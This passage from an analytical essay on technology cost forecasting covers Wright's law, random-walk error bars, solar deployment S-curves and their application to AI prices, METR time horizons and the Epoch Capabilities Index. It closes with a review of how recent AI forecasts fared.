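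A more basic limitation is that the paper assumes deployment instead of forecasting it. The 80% is the chance that the Fast Transition would save money if it happened, not the chance that it will happen. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the scenario is plausible because it roughly continues past growth, but adds that it would probably need strong policies. On the other hand, the scenarios are fixed, so deployment of a technology continues in the simulations even when it turns out to be expensive. Real planners would switch to something cheaper, which would reduce the losses in the worst cases.

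The dispute over causation has a limited effect on the estimated total savings. Way and colleagues repeated the analysis with Moore's law, under which costs fall with time regardless of how much is built, and reached similar conclusions. But if time alone makes panels cheaper, the argument for hurrying is weaker, because a country that waits can buy cheap panels later without having paid for the expensive ones, although it keeps paying for fossil fuels in the meantime.

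Recent data suggest that many conventional cost projections are still too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) points out that experts expected battery packs for electric trucks to reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but battery packs reached that price in 2024. pv magazine reports on a study in which about half of the 2050 cost projections for large solar plants roughly matched current prices, which were about $500 per kilowatt in 2023. These figures are evidence against the pessimistic projections, but they do not test Way and colleagues' probabilities. Some recent prices may also be temporarily low, like those of the solar modules sold below cost.

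### Comparing the models with experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and statistical cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They made the statistical forecasts with four methods, based on either time or deployment, using data up to various past years. The expert forecasts came from earlier studies that asked experts for a range of future costs.

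The statistical methods' medians were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The statistical methods' 90% ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. The experts were both too pessimistic and overconfident. In separate forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

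Six technologies are a small sample, especially since all are in the same sector and the longest forecast covers only ten years. The statistical forecasts were also biased, with costs falling further than the median forecast for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market forces had changed the energy sector, which would have affected several technologies at once. If so, treating the shocks to different technologies as independent would understate the uncertainty about the cost of the whole energy system.

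Forecasters still need experts when a technology is too new to have a cost history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a promising method in which researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, then use the learning rates of similar technologies. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

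### Forecasting deployment as well

Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast the quantity that Way and colleagues had to assume. They collected the growth histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the histories follow S-curves of much the same shape. In their model, the growth rate when deployment has reached Y is

k[1 − (Y/L)^(2/3)]

Here k is the initial growth rate and L is the level at which deployment stops rising. Growth is nearly exponential while Y is small and slows as Y approaches L. The power of 2/3 makes the slowdown begin earlier than in the standard logistic curve, which has a power of 1.

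In hindcasts, the median forecasts were typically within a factor of two of actual deployment, even when made decades ahead, with only 5% of the eventual growth complete. The raw forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow, so the authors widened them to match the hindcast errors. Wagenvoort explains in his thesis that the sample contains only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated final level. Leaving out technologies that failed early could make the forecasts too optimistic.

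Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. The median is similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and about 45 times what solar supplied in 2024. The range is wide because solar is still growing almost exponentially, and it is hard to tell from the data when growth will slow. The range for wind, which already shows signs of slowing, is 4 to 17 PWh.

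They conclude that the world will probably meet ambitious climate targets sooner than most people expect. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, emphasise instead that wind and solar growth still needs to accelerate to meet climate goals. They base their projections on growth in individual countries, where long periods of fairly steady growth alternate with short bursts.

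Combining the solar forecast with Wright's law gives a rough cost forecast by date, assuming that cumulative module production grows in proportion to solar generation and ω stays at −0.38. The median module price in 2050 would then be 57% below its 2024 level if solar generation reaches 18 PWh, 76% below at 85 PWh, and 85% below at 290 PWh. A sixteenfold difference in deployment changes the median price by less than a factor of three. Future cost shocks and the error in ω add much more uncertainty. Over 26 years they produce a 90% range whose top is about twenty times its bottom, so knowing future solar deployment exactly would narrow the price forecast only a little.

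## Applying the method to AI prices and capabilities

The 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied include transistors, memory chips and hard drives, but no AI systems. Farmer now leads a programme on forecasting technological change, and INET Oxford lists the programme's two domains as the energy transition and the performance and spread of AI. The forecasts in this section are illustrations that apply the 2016 formulas to public data, and they do not come from the programme.

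The method needs fixed units, regular observations and enough history. No AI series has all three.

### Three candidate series

The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance is the closest match to the costs the method was designed to forecast. A forecaster picks a level, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-4, and tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $60 per million of output. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, at $0.15 and $0.60. In 16 months, the input price fell by a factor of 200 and the output price by a factor of 100.

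Two data points are too few for the method, though, and the price history for a given capability level can't start until a model first reaches it. For GPT-4's level, that leaves only three yearly changes by the end of 2026, and the error formula requires more than three. Prices per token can also mislead. Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token but more expensive per task.

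METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

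GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimated trend depends on the starting date. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The units of this series change with the set of tasks. In the January update, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, which cut the original GPT-4's horizon by 35%, raised GPT-5's by 55%, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR also ran short of difficult tasks, and it states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are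 improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Equal percentage changes in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to an hour between March 2024 and March 2025, and much of that increase was within the 2-to-30-minute range.

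The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, so it can keep rising after models reach the top score on any single test. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By November 2026 it had reached 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. A point has no meaning outside the index, but the best score rises roughly in a straight line, so a forecaster can apply the random walk to the scores without taking logarithms.

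Epoch's published scores allow a small test of this. The best scores at the end of each quarter from September 2024 to June 2026 give seven quarterly changes, with an average of 3.7 points and a standard deviation of 1.4. Starting from 162.5 in June, the plain random walk gives a median of 169.9 for the end of 2026 and a 95% range of 164 to 176. It gives a probability of about 6% for a score of 174 or more, which the best models reached weeks before the year ended. The comparison is rough, because Epoch's table and Globaia differ by four points on GPT-4's score in March 2023.

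Of the three, the index is the easiest to forecast but the hardest to interpret. The time horizon, the one most people want to extrapolate, is easy to interpret but hard to forecast.

### A worked forecast of the time horizon

In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019. The drift is therefore (ln 2)/(7/12), or 1.19 a year, and it is positive because the horizon is rising. Suppose the window is m = 6 yearly changes and the horizon of the forecast is τ = 3 years. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across their technologies suggests a volatility of

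K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92

The median forecast is a rise by a factor of e^(3 × 1.19), or 35, over three years. With θ = 0.63, A*/(1 + θ²) is 6.98, so the standard deviation is 0.92 × √6.98 = 2.44 log units. This is a factor of about 11 in either direction, or two years of progress at this pace. From 12 hours in February 2026, the median rises to about 420 hours in February 2029, which is two and a half months of full-time work. The range within one standard deviation of the median is 37 to 4,900 hours.

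This forecast also implies a 7% chance that the longest horizon will be shorter in 2029 than in 2026. That makes no sense for a record, which can fall only if METR revises its estimates.

The alternative is to measure both drift and volatility from the horizon series itself. The table shows the results for two periods, using METR's January estimates and the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. It leaves out the autocorrelation correction, which Farmer and Lafond tuned on yearly changes, so the factor of 11 becomes 7.

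| Data | Growth per year | Volatility | Median rise in 3 years | One standard deviation | Median in February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, volatility from other technologies | 3.3 times | 0.92 | 35 times | factor of 7 | 420 hours |
| Three yearly changes, March 2023 to March 2026 | 5.9 times | 1.52 | 206 times | factor of 42 | 2,500 hours |
| Four quarterly changes, February 2025 to February 2026 | 12 times | 0.35 | 1,728 times | factor of 3.4 | 20,700 hours |

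The medians differ by a factor of about 50, and the volatilities by a factor of four. Volatility is high over the three-year period because the horizon hardly changed in the first year and then grew more than tenfold in each of the next two. Growth over the last year alone looks very smooth.

That smoothness is hard to trust, partly because the series tracks only records. A disappointing model leaves the record unchanged, so the series never shows a fall, whereas a price can rise again after a bad year. The estimate also rests on only four changes. If the shocks are normally distributed, the 95% range for the true volatility is about 0.20 to 1.3, which includes the 0.92 borrowed from other technologies.

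That borrowed figure is also uncertain, because it requires extending the fitted line well beyond its data. The fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing, has a drift of 0.84 a year. At a drift of 1.19, their alternative fit, which uses the logarithms of drift and volatility, gives a volatility of 0.57 instead of 0.92. At the most recent year's drift of 2.49, it gives 0.98 instead of 1.9.

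Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast depends heavily on the last observation, so if the true figure were 5.3 hours, the median in the last row of the table would fall from 20,700 hours to about 790.

An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same constant leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but this bias remains untested.

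### Could the drift change?

All of these forecasts assume a constant drift. AI gives an unusual reason to doubt that, because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

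The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

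Farmer and Lafond's error bars already reflect the broken trends in their data, but that is much less reassuring for AI. On the Epoch index, the quarterly data used above give a median rise of 44 points over three years, with a standard deviation of 8. If the drift doubled, the rise would be more than five standard deviations above the median. Even a 1.4-fold increase in drift would put the rise two standard deviations above it. Error bars measured during a steady period cannot account for a change like this, and Farmer and Lafond's sample, which is mostly chemicals, probably contains nothing comparable.

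The drift could also fall. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, future growth follows a simple rule:

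future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

These are growth rates of logarithms, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

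Like Wright's law, the rule ties progress to an input that planners can project. It also has the same weakness, since a history of steady growth can't show what would happen if the input slowed. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use different amounts of compute but the same algorithms. The log of the horizon rose roughly in line with the log of compute, with some levelling off at the top. They describe this evidence as limited.

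Much depends on whether compute or labour is the bottleneck in research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is compute, which rules out a "software-only singularity", where AIs doing research keep speeding up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But METR's evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, the proportional rule is already failing at one leading company. Compute growth has not slowed there either, since Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

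Some people expect growth faster than exponential even without a sudden break. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI has since found that its index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15 around April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. With so little data, it is hard to tell a single break from continuous acceleration. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

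A forecaster who believes in the break can drop the data from before it. Longer windows did better in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, but the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 could be a specific enough reason to make an exception. Using less data makes the error from estimating the drift much larger. With one year of data and a three-year forecast, uncertainty about the drift contributes three times as much variance as future shocks do.

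### What the forecast number would mean

If the median in the first row of the table is right, a model in 2029 will have a horizon of 420 hours. It would complete half of the METR-style tasks that take people that long, or about two and a half months of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can score. The human times come from people with little prior context, who are more like new contractors than experienced employees. METR says that even an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to vary greatly between fields.

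A trend on tasks that models are learning to do is also weak evidence about tasks they have barely started to learn. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

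The Epoch index has a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These are limits on what a forecaster can conclude from the series, not faults in the forecasting method. Cheap solar modules do not guarantee cheap electricity either, but analysts can list the other costs of electricity and add them up. Nobody has a comparable list of what it takes to get from a benchmark score to a finished job.

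### How recent AI forecasts have done

With so many reasons for caution, one might expect forecasters who extrapolated AI trends to have overshot. Most forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
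| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

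Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, which is consistent with AI systems doing better on tests than at completing real work.

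Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal steps, but when a benchmark is new, a move from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Cotra made a similar compromise between trends. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

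Most of these misses stem from the same surge in AI progress, so they are less independent than they look. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated this surge, but weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate progress over the next few years.

A mechanical forecast would also have been too low. In February 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. The seven-month doubling time gave a median forecast of 3.3 hours a year later, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. With the volatility of 0.92 taken from other technologies, the random walk gave about a 9% chance of 12 hours or more, so the outcome was surprising but well within the error bars. With the volatility of 0.35 measured from the smooth recent year, the chance would have been about one in 3,000.
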